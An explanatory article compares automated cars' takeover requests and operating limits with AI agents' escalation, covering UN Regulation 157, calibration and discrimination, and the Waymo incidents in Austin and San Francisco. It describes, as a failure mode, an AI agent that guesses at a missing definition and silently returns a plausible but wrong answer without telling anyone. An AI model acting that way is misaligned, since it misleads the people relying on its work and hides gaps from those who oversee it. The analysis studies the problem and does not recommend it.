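# When automation asks for human help: operating limits in vehicles and self-assessment in AI agents

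## What do a vehicle's takeover request and an AI agent's escalation have in common?

A takeover request is an automated vehicle's signal that its driver must resume driving. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent (a language model that uses tools to do things like edit files, run code or send messages) is escalation, which means passing a decision or question to a person instead of acting. In both cases the machine starts the exchange. The person may be reading email or doing other work and will probably not step in without a signal, so what triggers the signal matters a great deal.

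Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot system can drive an S-Class in slow motorway traffic in Germany. It does not cover heavy rain, snowstorms, ice, heavy fog or temporary roadworks, as Seymour (2022) reported in *L3 ALKS*, a trade-magazine feature. When sensors detect heavy rain, a red display, sounds and haptic cues prompt the driver to take the wheel. If the driver does nothing for 10 seconds, the car brakes to a controlled stop and turns on its hazard lights. If the driver still does not respond, it places an emergency call and unlocks the doors. The California DMV (2023), the state's vehicle regulator, also excluded heavy rain in its permit for Drive Pilot, which limited the system to highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour.

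A user might ask a coding agent for a database query that counts "quick pit stops". The agent can write the query, but neither the request nor the database defines how short a stop has to be to count as quick. The agent can ask the user, or it can pick a cut-off that seems reasonable and return a number that looks just like a correct one. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on gaps like this. The paper calls the skill selective escalation, which means recognising, partway through a task, that neither exploration nor inference will close a gap, and taking it to someone who knows more. Commercial coding agents such as Claude Code already have a tool for putting questions to the user, so the hard part is recognising when they need to ask.

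Someone at Mercedes had decided years earlier that heavy rain was a problem, so the sensors only had to detect it. But nobody had written a rule for the agent about undefined pit stops.

### Operating limits, and what happens at them

A driving system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions in which its maker designs it to work. These conditions, such as road type, speed, weather, light and traffic, can be very exact. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), an international standard for writing such definitions, gives the example of a system that can handle only light rain, defined as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. One condition can also depend on another. A system might have a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain.

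The vehicle issues a takeover request when it is about to leave its ODD or a sensor fails. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) calls this a transition demand and counts bad weather, roadworks and missing lane markings among the events that may require one. If nobody takes over, the vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reduce the danger by itself, usually by stopping. Mercedes-Benz gives a severe health problem as one reason a driver might not respond.

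An agent has no list like this for most of its work, but it usually has more time. A car at 60 km/h has to keep driving safely until its driver has put down a phone, looked up and taken over. A coding agent that has sent a question can usually leave the files alone until a reply comes, even if that takes until the next morning.

### Who has to respond

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Three of them matter here because they assign the duty to respond to different parties. The definitions, which SAE wrote with ISO, appear in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems for on-road motor vehicles*.

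At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver constantly supervises it. If something goes wrong, the driver must respond, whether or not a warning sounds. The UN's rules for such systems, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, describe them as supporting but not replacing the driver.

At Level 3 the system does all the driving inside its ODD. The driver can attend to something else but must take over on request. If a radar sensor fails and the car can no longer reliably detect objects in its path, the system issues the request, slows down, and keeps driving for several seconds to give the driver time to take over. Some Level 3 systems can also park the car on a clear hard shoulder, but Level 3 does not guarantee that they can do so everywhere.

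At Level 4, the driver has no duty to take over. The system must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stop without anyone's help. For example, a driverless car that develops a fault in a city centre turns on its hazard flashers, moves to the side of the road, parks and calls for help. A person elsewhere can still give the vehicle information or advice, which is called remote assistance, but the vehicle keeps doing the driving.

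So the takeover request matters most at Level 3, and Level 3 cars are rare. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that Mercedes was shelving Drive Pilot and that BMW planned to discontinue its own system, which worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Other makers are still working on Level 3. The Chinese carmaker BYD, for example, has a permit to test it at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). Regulators have moved on to full autonomy, and a UN forum adopted the first global rules for it in June, according to UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

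The levels were made for vehicles, but the question of who must respond also applies to software agents. A programmer who reads and approves every edit is roughly like a Level 2 driver. One who leaves an agent alone for three hours, expecting a message if anything is unclear, is closer to a Level 3 driver. That programmer depends on the message as the driver with the email depends on the red display, but usually has no agreed list of what will trigger the message.

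### Three reasons to involve a person

A system may need a person because it cannot do the task, because it can do the task but does not know what the person wants, or because it has the ability and the instructions but lacks the authority.

An agent can run into all three in one afternoon. It fails to find the cause of a bug because it lacks the ability. It can't tell what the user meant by the undefined pit stops, however skilled it is. Then it finds that the quickest repair is to delete a customer's records, which it could easily do but has no authority to decide. Trinh and colleagues' test focuses on not knowing what the person wants, and they found that such gaps take several forms. Information can be missing, as with the pit stops. A request can be ambiguous, as with "countries in the Middle East", which includes different countries for different users. Or the instructions can contradict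 each other, as when someone requests statistics on schools in northern California and then names schools in the south.

A vehicle's operating limits are almost entirely about whether the system is able to drive. It might be unable to in heavy rain, after a radar failure, or when a crash scene blocks the lane. The limits focus on ability because of how the SAE definitions divide up driving. The system takes over the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling. A person still decides whether, when and where to travel, so the system rarely has to work out what its user wants.

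An ODD can also be limited to certain regions or states, and some of those limits reflect legal authority rather than the car's skill. S&P Global (2026) noted that each country must write the UN's Level 3 rules into national law before anyone can use such a car there, and that only a few had done so, among them Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic. A car that can handle a German motorway could probably handle a similar road in a neighbouring country that hasn't adopted the rules, but the law doesn't allow its use there. Limits can also reflect liability. The manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, and S&P Global gave this as the reason makers kept the limits so narrow.

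An ODD for a coding agent could list the programming languages, file types and database systems that the agent handles well. The pit-stop query would fall within all of those limits, and the agent could still return the wrong number. The success of operating limits in cars is evidence that they help with failures of ability, but only weak evidence that they help with missing instructions, because the designers of automated cars have mostly kept that problem out of the system's job.

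### Four outcomes, one of them silent

Whatever the reason for needing a person, each task has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the system needed help and whether it requested help.

The system works as intended when it requests help it needs, or when it needs no help and requests none. If it requests help it doesn't need, it interrupts someone needlessly. If it needs help but doesn't request it, the result is a silent failure, in which the system carries on and gets the task wrong without stopping or warning anyone.

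Trinh and colleagues draw a similar grid, but they cross asking with success instead of with whether help is needed. The cell they call dangerous is "confident failure", where the agent never asks and delivers something plausible but wrong. They treat success without asking as luck because they built every task in their test so that an agent could hardly pass it without help. In ordinary work, many tasks need no help, and an agent that completes one without asking has done well. Crossing asking with need separates these cases from lucky guesses.

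Needless interruptions are less dangerous than silent failures, but they still make automation less useful. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that asks its user fifty questions on every task is slower than doing the work by hand. Carmakers found that even justified requests can frustrate customers. S&P Global listed regular deactivation among the reasons early Level 3 systems disappointed customers, who had paid €6,000 to €7,000 for them. Those requests may all have been correct, because the car really was leaving its ODD, but customers still had to keep taking back the wheel.

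How often a system asks for help is easy to count, but it is a poor way to judge the system. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, 20 need a person and will go wrong without one. Two systems could each escalate 20 tasks but differ in how many of those tasks need a person.

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a person, escalated | 16 | 4 |
| Needed a person, did not escalate (silent failure) | 4 | 16 |
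| Needed no person, escalated (needless interruption) | 4 | 16 |
| Needed no person, did not escalate | 76 | 64 |

Both systems escalate 20% of tasks, which is also the share that needs a person. On a dashboard that shows only this rate, they look identical and ideal, but System B has four times as many silent failures. It does no better than choosing 20 of the 100 tasks at random, which would on average catch 4 of the 20 that need a person.

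Making System B ask more often doesn't solve the problem either. If it escalated all 100 tasks, it would have no silent failures, but its user would be doing the work. The two systems differ in which tasks they escalate, and measuring that requires finding out afterwards which tasks needed a person. This is difficult for silent failures because, by definition, nothing drew attention to them at the time.

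Vehicles can fail silently too, despite their lists. ISO concedes that, in practice, no ODD definition covers everything a vehicle may meet where it is deployed. If the list omits a condition the system can't handle, meeting that condition may not trigger a takeover request.

### Two ways for confidence to be good

An agent without a list can instead use self-assessment, its own estimate of whether it will succeed or has what it needs. For example, it might attach a confidence to each task and escalate whenever that confidence is below a set level, the escalation threshold. Confidence estimates can be good in two separate ways, which people often confuse.

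Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual success. A well-calibrated agent completes 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to assign higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to those that will fail.

An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell which tasks it should escalate. If it can finish 80 of the same 100 tasks alone and reports 80% confidence on every one, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it can finish from those it can't. If it has to choose 20 to escalate, it can only guess, so it does as well as System B.

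Suppose another agent reports 99% confidence on each of the 80 tasks it will finish and 95% on each of the 20 it will fail. Its calibration is very poor, because it completes none of the 20 tasks it rated at 95%. Its discrimination is perfect, though, so a threshold of 97% sends all 20 to a person and leaves no silent failures. But someone has to know to set the threshold there. At 90%, which sounds cautious enough, the agent would escalate nothing and fail all 20 tasks silently.

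Discrimination therefore determines how well any threshold can sort the tasks, while calibration lets a person choose a sensible threshold before seeing the results. System A, with 16 catches, has fairly good discrimination, but the table does not show how well calibrated it is.

### A difference of degree

A vehicle's takeover request can depend on self-assessment, as an AI agent's escalation depends on its confidence, and not only on outside conditions such as rain detected by a sensor. Drive Pilot's limits included some self-assessment. Its California permit excluded heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads, along with any other weather "determined to impact performance" of the system, which in effect required continued checks on that performance. Under the UN's Level 3 rules, a car must continuously check its own detection range, the distance at which its sensors can reliably recognise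 a target.

Some vehicles also ask for help when no operating limit is apparent. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped in clear, dry daylight and sent a remote worker a question about a school bus, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This question resembles the coding agent's question about pit stops much more closely than it resembles the red display in the rain.

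Agents can also have fixed limits. A company can require an agent to get approval before it deletes a file or makes a payment, however confident the agent is. Most real systems combine fixed limits with self-assessment, and they differ in how much people decide in advance and how much they leave to the machine at the time.

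## How does a vehicle detect that it has reached its operating limits?

A car takes many readings because no single sensor can detect that the car has left its ODD. Software called a monitor compares these readings with limits that engineers set before the car went on sale. If a reading crosses its limit, or is about to, the car issues a takeover request.

### From a list of conditions to a set of readings

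ISO 34503 is the standard for listing a vehicle's operating conditions. Its public draft, *Road Vehicles* (2022), sorts these conditions into three groups. Scenery is whatever stays in one place, such as lanes, junctions and road signs. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, light and the car's data connection. Dynamic elements are things that move, including other traffic and the car itself. A drawbridge counts as scenery because it stays in the same place, even when nobody can drive across it.

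Makers can choose how much detail to give, but a vague entry commits them to covering more conditions. If a maker lists rainfall without specifying its intensity, the car has to cope with every intensity in the standard, so a maker whose car can manage only light rain has to write that down. Each entry also needs an objective measurement, such as millimetres of rain per hour, because engineers might disagree about whether rain is heavy.

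A car can easily measure its speed, and simple sensors can measure daylight or detect water on the windscreen. Position is harder to measure. The car estimates it by combining satellite positioning with data from its other sensors and matching the result to a map. Engineers call the car's certainty about this estimate localisation confidence. If the estimate could be 20 metres out, the car may not be able to tell a motorway from the service road beside it, so it can't tell whether it is inside its ODD. Detecting lane markings requires a camera and software that recognises paint, and detecting roadworks requires software that can interpret cones, barriers and temporary signs.

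The car also gets readings from the continuous self-checks required by UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 motorway systems. For example, the car confirms that, since starting, it has detected at least one object at the maximum detection distance its maker declares.

### Leaving a margin

The ISO draft calls for the monitor to forecast an approaching limit while there is still time to respond, because reacting after the car has crossed it would often be too late. Forecasting is easy for a motorway exit, which is on the map, and much harder for a sudden storm. A limit can also include a duration. In one of the draft's examples, the limit is two minutes of heavy rain, so a short cloudburst would not trigger a request.

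A vehicle that reaches a limit doesn't always need a person to take over. If a car's top speed is lower in rain, as in ISO's example, the car can stay within its ODD by slowing down when rain starts, and the driver can go on reading email. Engineers call this reduced operation a degraded mode. Some monitors can start a degraded mode before normal driving becomes unsafe, according to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), a paper on the design of driverless vehicles.

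### What Regulation 157 requires

Regulation 157 applies to systems that drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver can switch the system on only if its self-check passes, the road and weather are suitable, and the driver is belted in and available. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the car must normally issue a takeover request at once. For example, it issues one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second.

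Carmakers must also declare the types of situation in which their cars will ask for human help. The United Nations text sets different requirements depending on how much notice the car has and how serious the problem is.

| Trigger | Examples | When the request must start | Earliest start of the minimal risk manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned event | The car's motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds | 10 seconds after the request starts |
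| Unplanned event | Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, a load falling from a lorry | On detection | 10 seconds after the request starts |
| Failure | A single broken sensor | Immediately on detection | 10 seconds after the request starts |
| Severe failure | Loss of power supply, brake failure | Immediately on detection | Immediately |

A car covers a lot of road in 10 seconds. At 130 km/h it travels 36.1 metres per second, or about 361 metres before the manoeuvre can begin. It then has to brake. The regulation normally limits braking in this manoeuvre to 4 metres per second squared, and the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate:

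36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

So a car that holds its speed until the manoeuvre begins must issue the request at least 524 metres before its exit, which it can do easily with a good map.

The car has to detect unplanned events with its sensors. For a top speed of 130 km/h, the regulation requires a forward detection range of at least 150 metres. The car covers that distance in about four seconds, so it can't count on detecting roadworks 10 seconds before it reaches them. The 150-metre minimum is based on braking distance. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared from 130 km/h stops in about 130 metres, which leaves roughly half a second to react.

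The required range is therefore long enough for the car to stop by itself, but too short to give the driver the full 10 seconds first. The car has to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over, and it must be able to stop for a blocked lane without help, since it may have to deal with the roadworks alone.

Fog or spray can shorten the detection range, and the regulation requires the car to detect this and compensate by keeping the system off, slowing down, or handing control back to the driver. The regulation's table sets a top speed of 80 km/h for a range of 60 metres. If fog cut a car's range from 150 metres to 60, the car would have to slow to about that speed or hand over control. Makers must also show that wear and ageing won't reduce the range below the required minimum during the car's life.

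### If the driver does not respond

The request begins with a visual signal plus a sound or vibration. Within four seconds it must intensify and, if the car is moving, include a vibration or other physical cue. If the driver is watching a film on the car's own screen, it must stop as soon as the request starts.

When the minimal risk manoeuvre begins, the car turns on its hazard lights and heads for the least risky stopping place it can reach. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to get to the hard shoulder. Systems approved only for speeds up to 60 km/h may stop in their lane. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites 2024 work by Lee and colleagues showing that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the car stops both affect safety after a fault.

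The system also has to check beforehand that the driver could respond, which in effect makes an available driver one of its operating conditions. It looks for signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and it must have detected at least two kinds in the past 30 seconds to treat the driver as available. Otherwise the car warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car issues a takeover request.

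### Cars with nobody to ask

A driverless car cannot hand over to a driver, so it needs another response when it reaches the edge of its ODD. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two parallel sets of rules, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which cover both driverless cars and cars with a driver on standby. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a record from the UN commission that hosts the forum, lists China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among those that voted for the global regulation.

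Regulation 185 is not in force yet. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave countries six months to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month. The global regulation has no direct force in any country. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, governments that belong to the underlying agreement are expected to start writing it into national law, but they can decline if they give a reason. China has its own mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

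Under the new rules, makers must describe each system's ODD, including its geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and traffic, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft. The system must then detect when those conditions are no longer met. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on what happens after a driverless vehicle stops, describes the same duty under existing European rules, which require the system to recognise the limits of its ODD and its own technical faults.

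The June rules separate features that rely on a "fallback user", a person who must be ready to take over, from features that don't. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the official guidance, interprets the rules as requiring both kinds to aim to stop the vehicle in a safe place, in line with traffic rules, after it leaves its ODD. The proposal corrected an earlier suggestion that one kind could meet a lower standard. The rules call this stopped state a mitigated risk condition. A car with a fallback user can try a handover first, but a car without one has to reach that state by itself. It may still be able to ask a remote worker for advice, as the Waymo car in Austin did.

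Regulators are still working out the details. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises several working papers from the autumn. In one, four countries and a European road safety group pointed out that the new text doesn't clearly define when a handover begins, which makes it hard to say how long the person has had to respond. The same group wants a car to go straight to a mitigated risk condition when there isn't enough time for a handover. The UK raised the question of what a driverless car should do when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

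### Proving it with a safety case

Regulation 157 sets many of its requirements as numbers, such as 10 seconds and 150 metres. Sidley noted that the draft global regulation had no quantitative performance requirements. For example, it required the system to detect and respond to objects relevant to its driving, but set no distance. A single set of distances would hardly suit both a city robotaxi and a motorway lorry. Both new regulations rely more on the maker's safety management, a safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests. Japan's representative explained this to the forum in March, according to the meeting record in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

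A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through one for automated lorries that drive between depots. The safety case's main claim is that a lorry causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. To support this, the maker has to show that the lorry correctly classifies the conditions around it and recognises when they fall outside the ODD. The paper suggests adding a claim that this recognition leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre.

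Each claim needs its own evidence, because any step can fail even when the others work. A lorry might measure rain accurately but compare it with the wrong limit, or recognise that it has left its operational design domain (ODD) but fail to stop. If tests show that its camera system often classifies the weather incorrectly, the maker can improve the sensors or narrow the ODD, but must also revise the safety argument.

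This gives makers freedom to design different kinds of vehicle, but they also write the argument for their own product, so much depends on how rigorously assessors challenge it. According to UNECE, the global regulation requires makers to provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and to keep monitoring their vehicles after release. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), the events they must report include a vehicle's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. Such reports can reveal a badly chosen limit, but only after vehicles with that limit are on public roads.

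### What a written limit does well

People can test a written limit before anyone relies on it. If a car's limit is 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour, engineers can produce heavier rain on a test track and see whether the car issues a request. They know beforehand what the car should do, so the result is easy to judge. The ISO draft calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, including attempts to switch the system on where it shouldn't work. Nobody can prepare a similar test for every vague phrase that a coding agent might encounter.

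The limit also doesn't depend on how well the car seems to be driving. A car might be holding its lane perfectly in heavy rain and still have to hand over control. This is useful because a system's driving may show no sign that it is about to fail.

Drivers can learn a written limit too. The ISO draft requires a definition of the limits that users can understand and take into account. For example, a driver who knows that heavy rain is outside the limits can put the phone away on seeing dark clouds ahead, before the car issues any request.

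### When the monitor shares the driving system's errors

These strengths depend on correct readings, and for many conditions the only reading comes from software that interprets camera images. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Volkswagen, compiled 232 conditions that can affect automated driving, partly from ISO 34503. They included 55 kinds of road marking, 12 weather conditions and problems such as signs that are hard to read. Building a separate detector for each would take enormous effort, so the researchers tested four AI models that can interpret images. Three were general-purpose, and the fourth was a smaller model that specialises in tasks such as image captioning. None had special training for this task.

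The best results came from splitting the conditions among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for signs. Each expert was the same model, given different instructions, definitions and reasoning steps. Other ways of prompting could lower recall, the share of the pictured conditions that the model identified. So whether such a monitor detects a condition can depend on how an engineer words the instructions.

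The main image set was also easier than real driving. Most of the pictures showed daytime scenes, and the researchers chose each one because it showed its condition clearly, whereas a monitor matters most when the view is poor. The test on these images measured only recall, which doesn't count false alarms. In a car, false alarms could become needless takeover requests.

A more serious problem arises when the monitor and the driving system use the same perception software. On a motorway where the lane markings have worn away, for example, the software might mistake a straight seam in the tarmac for a marking. The driving system would follow the seam, and the monitor would record that markings were present. The camera would pass its self-check because it was working properly. Every reading would be within its limit even though the car was following the wrong line.

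Regulation 157 states that a single perception error, without any equipment failure, should not lead to a hazardous event. But it leaves manufacturers to describe how they will achieve this and to convince the assessors.

One remedy is to give the monitor another source of information, such as a rain sensor or a map. Another is to study where the perception software fails. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a separate monitor that learns from driving data which conditions an object detector can handle reliably, then expresses those conditions as a specification that people can read. Basing the limits on the detector's actual performance seems better than relying on engineers' guesses, but the monitor can learn only from conditions that appear in the data.

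Newer end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing how to drive, may make independent checks harder. Japan's paper for the October meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, warned that people can see little of how such a model reaches its decisions. The model may never produce a separate output, such as "lane markings present", that a monitor could check. These systems also depend less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy but could remove a source of information that doesn't rely on the camera.

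### Conditions nobody listed

Even with accurate readings, a monitor can't detect a condition that is missing from the list. For example, a car might mistake a road sign carried on the lorry ahead for the actual speed limit. The road type, weather, light and speed are all within the ODD, and the sensors are working, so nothing triggers a request unless someone anticipated this case.

The wording of UN Regulation 157 shows how hard it is to solve this problem through regulation. It defines an unplanned event as one that is unknown in advance but "assumed as very likely in happening", so the definition covers only events that someone has already thought of. Another clause more broadly requires the system to recognise every situation in which it needs to return control to the driver. But for an unplanned event, the duty to issue a request begins only when the system detects the event, so it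 never begins if the system misses the event.

Software can also have gaps in what it has learned to handle inside the ODD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of software that recognises traffic signs in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the car's ODD, but the software may also fail to recognise a rare European sign, which is inside the ODD, if only a few training images included it. A monitor that checks only the road type and region would not detect this problem, because both are within the ODD.

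The limits that engineers write for a whole vehicle may not match the limits of its learned parts. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on automated aircraft landing, notes that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the conditions a system will face. A complete list of those conditions is therefore hardest to write for the tasks given to machine learning.

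These gaps are also difficult to find afterwards. Cars approved under Regulation 157 must record every takeover request, with its cause and the time to the nearest second. The record has no entry for a request the car should have issued but didn't, so the first sign of a missing limit may be an emergency manoeuvre or a collision.

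## What happens when driverless cars ask for help on their own judgement?

A Waymo car can be inside its ODD, with every sensor working, and still send a question to a person because its software can't determine what is in front of it or whether to go. Because the software assesses for itself when it needs help, Waymo's remote assistance is the closest thing on the road to an AI agent's escalation. In the past year, a remote worker in Austin gave a car the wrong answer, and cars in San Francisco sent more questions than the staff could handle. Cars also drove into closed lanes on California's freeways, and no one has reported that they asked for help first.

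### How a Waymo car asks

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, employs remote staff to answer questions from its cars, according to *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. Waymo (2026) described one kind of question in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service. When a traffic light loses power, the car treats the junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases it first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can safely go, and waits for an answer before moving.

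A takeover request hands over the driving, whereas a driverless car's question to an assistant hands over only one judgement, and the car may not accept the answer. Smith, a legal scholar, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars' software may have rejected everything the assistants could suggest during San Francisco's power cut.

Unlike a coding agent, a car at a junction obstructs traffic while it waits for a reply. Smith argues that this affects the system's classification. If the car keeps moving safely or reaches a proper stopping place while it waits, it counts as Level 4. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better label, because the car depends on a person to resolve the situation.

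### Austin: a good question and a wrong answer

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was heading east in Austin when a school bus on the other side of the road stopped for children. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and three others drove past the bus.

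The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind the Waymo car followed. The NTSB reported that nobody crashed.

The car passes if the only test is whether it asked for help when it needed it. It had stopped, it had asked about the right thing, and it would have stayed within the law if nobody had replied. The person made the mistake, so a count of missed escalations would not include it.

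Asking for help reduces errors only if the person is right more often than the system on the cases the system sends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars send human assistants 1,000 questions about school buses. The cars would get 50 wrong on their own and the assistants get 10 wrong, so asking prevents a net 40 errors. If the software improves so that the cars would get only 5 wrong, while the assistants still get 10 wrong, asking adds a net 5 errors even though the help process hasn't changed.

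A wrong "No" is also more dangerous than a wrong "Yes". In Austin, the wrong "No" sent the car past children boarding a bus, while a wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting a little longer. Waymo could require a second assistant to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. It could also make the car wait while its own cameras detect a stop arm, although that relies on the same recognition the car was unsure about.

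Outsiders know little about how well the assistants do this work. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, a trade-magazine article, summarises an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to Waymo and six other companies. Markey found that only Waymo used assistants overseas and that a substantial share of its assistants had no US driver's licence. The delay between car and assistant varied widely between companies, and each set its own threshold for a dangerous delay. Neither these findings nor the NTSB's account explains the answer in Austin, which came from Michigan.

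By then, Waymo cars had been passing school buses for months for a different reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 cars, traces the earlier cases to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on to get out of its way. The report does not mention any of the cars asking an assistant a question. Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November, after 12 citations.

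In the autumn, the cars moved off based on their own software's judgement, whereas in January a car waited, requested help and moved off based on a person's answer. A parent at the kerb could not tell the two apart, but fixing the first problem requires better software, while fixing the second requires better answers from the people who respond to the cars' requests.

Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more critical in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He counts two failed fixes and estimates very roughly that Waymo's cars were ten times worse than human drivers when it came to illegally passing school buses. Waymo says its cars were better than human drivers from the start. Human drivers also break this law often. Five of the six vehicles that passed the Austin bus were not Waymo's, and School Bus Fleet cites a survey figure of 39.3 million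 illegal passings in a year.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop running its cars during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. Koopman suggests that regulators could force such a pause, or remove the situation from a car's ODD, after repeated violations. A ban during those hours would be an ordinary written limit, which a car could obey by checking the time, without having to recognise a school bus.

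The NTSB is still investigating. By September 2026 it had published only the preliminary account of 3 March and had not determined a probable cause. Koopman expected the full report to take 12 to 24 months.

### San Francisco: too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, so the cars mostly handled the junctions well.

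Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars' requests for confirmation didn't rise well above the usual volume until about 5 PM. The assistants fell behind, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a response. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or bring them back.

Over the whole period, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, so staff or others had to retrieve it in at most 63 cases. Some of the stops were due to heavy traffic or other drivers' behaviour rather than dark signals, and Waymo's filing doesn't separate them by cause.

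A small calculation shows how a manageable number of questions can turn into gridlock. The numbers are invented. Suppose 30 assistants take 30 seconds over each request. Each clears two a minute, so together they clear 60. On an ordinary afternoon 50 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits long. Then the power fails and 100 arrive each minute, so the queue grows by 40 a minute:

(100 − 60) × 15 = 600 requests waiting after 15 minutes

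600 ÷ 60 = 10 minutes' wait for a new request

The number of requests has only doubled, but the wait has gone from seconds to ten minutes. Even if arrivals drop back to 50 a minute, the assistants can reduce the backlog by only 10 a minute, so they need another hour to clear it.

Thirty assistants would have been a reasonable number if the cars had kept asking for unrelated reasons. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask about once every 20 minutes, which gives the 50 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, the total for a minute typically differs from 50 by about 7 (the square root of 50). A minute with 100 requests would be so rare that a manager could ignore the possibility.

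A power cut makes the cars' requests for help correlated, because the cars all run the same software and are likely to be uncertain about the same kind of dark signal. If each car now asks every 10 minutes instead of every 20, the fleet sends 100 requests a minute until the lights come back. Staffing for the average number of requests doesn't help much, because the requests arrive together when each is hardest to answer quickly.

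Level 3 cars avoid this problem because each has its own driver. Remote assistance saves money by sharing a few people among many cars, which works only while few cars need help at once. The same limit would apply to a company whose AI agents all ask one small team for help.

Waiting cars can also create more work. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the jam, and argued that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause far worse delays than a staff shortage alone. When three Waymo cars are stopped in a row at a dark junction, someone has to handle their requests together. If the assistants answer the third car first, it still can't move, and the answer may be out of date by the time it can.

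Critics worried more about future emergencies than about this one. "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," Koopman told Reuters, in a report that Insurance Journal carried. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted federal rules to guarantee backup remote staff after a catastrophic failure. Both thought operators should need extra permits once their fleets pass a certain size. California's vehicle regulator has since updated its rules to cover the remote operation of driverless cars, according to a California State Assembly hearing paper.

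### Making the cars ask less

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of questions its cars ask. It had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and decided they no longer suited the fleet's size. Staff can now tell cars in a region that there is a blackout, so the cars need less confirmation that a signal is dark. Waymo expects them to cross "more decisively" as a result. It also set up an alert for surges in requests about dead signals, so that managers can act before the queue gets long.

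The blackout marker is a sensible fix if the extra information makes the cars right more often. But requests also fall if the cars become more confident without becoming more accurate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cars used to send 1,000 requests about dark signals and that their own plan was right in 980 of them. Dropping all the requests avoids 980 unnecessary waits but lets the cars make 20 mistakes without warning anyone. The marker is justified only to the extent that it reduces those 20 mistakes.

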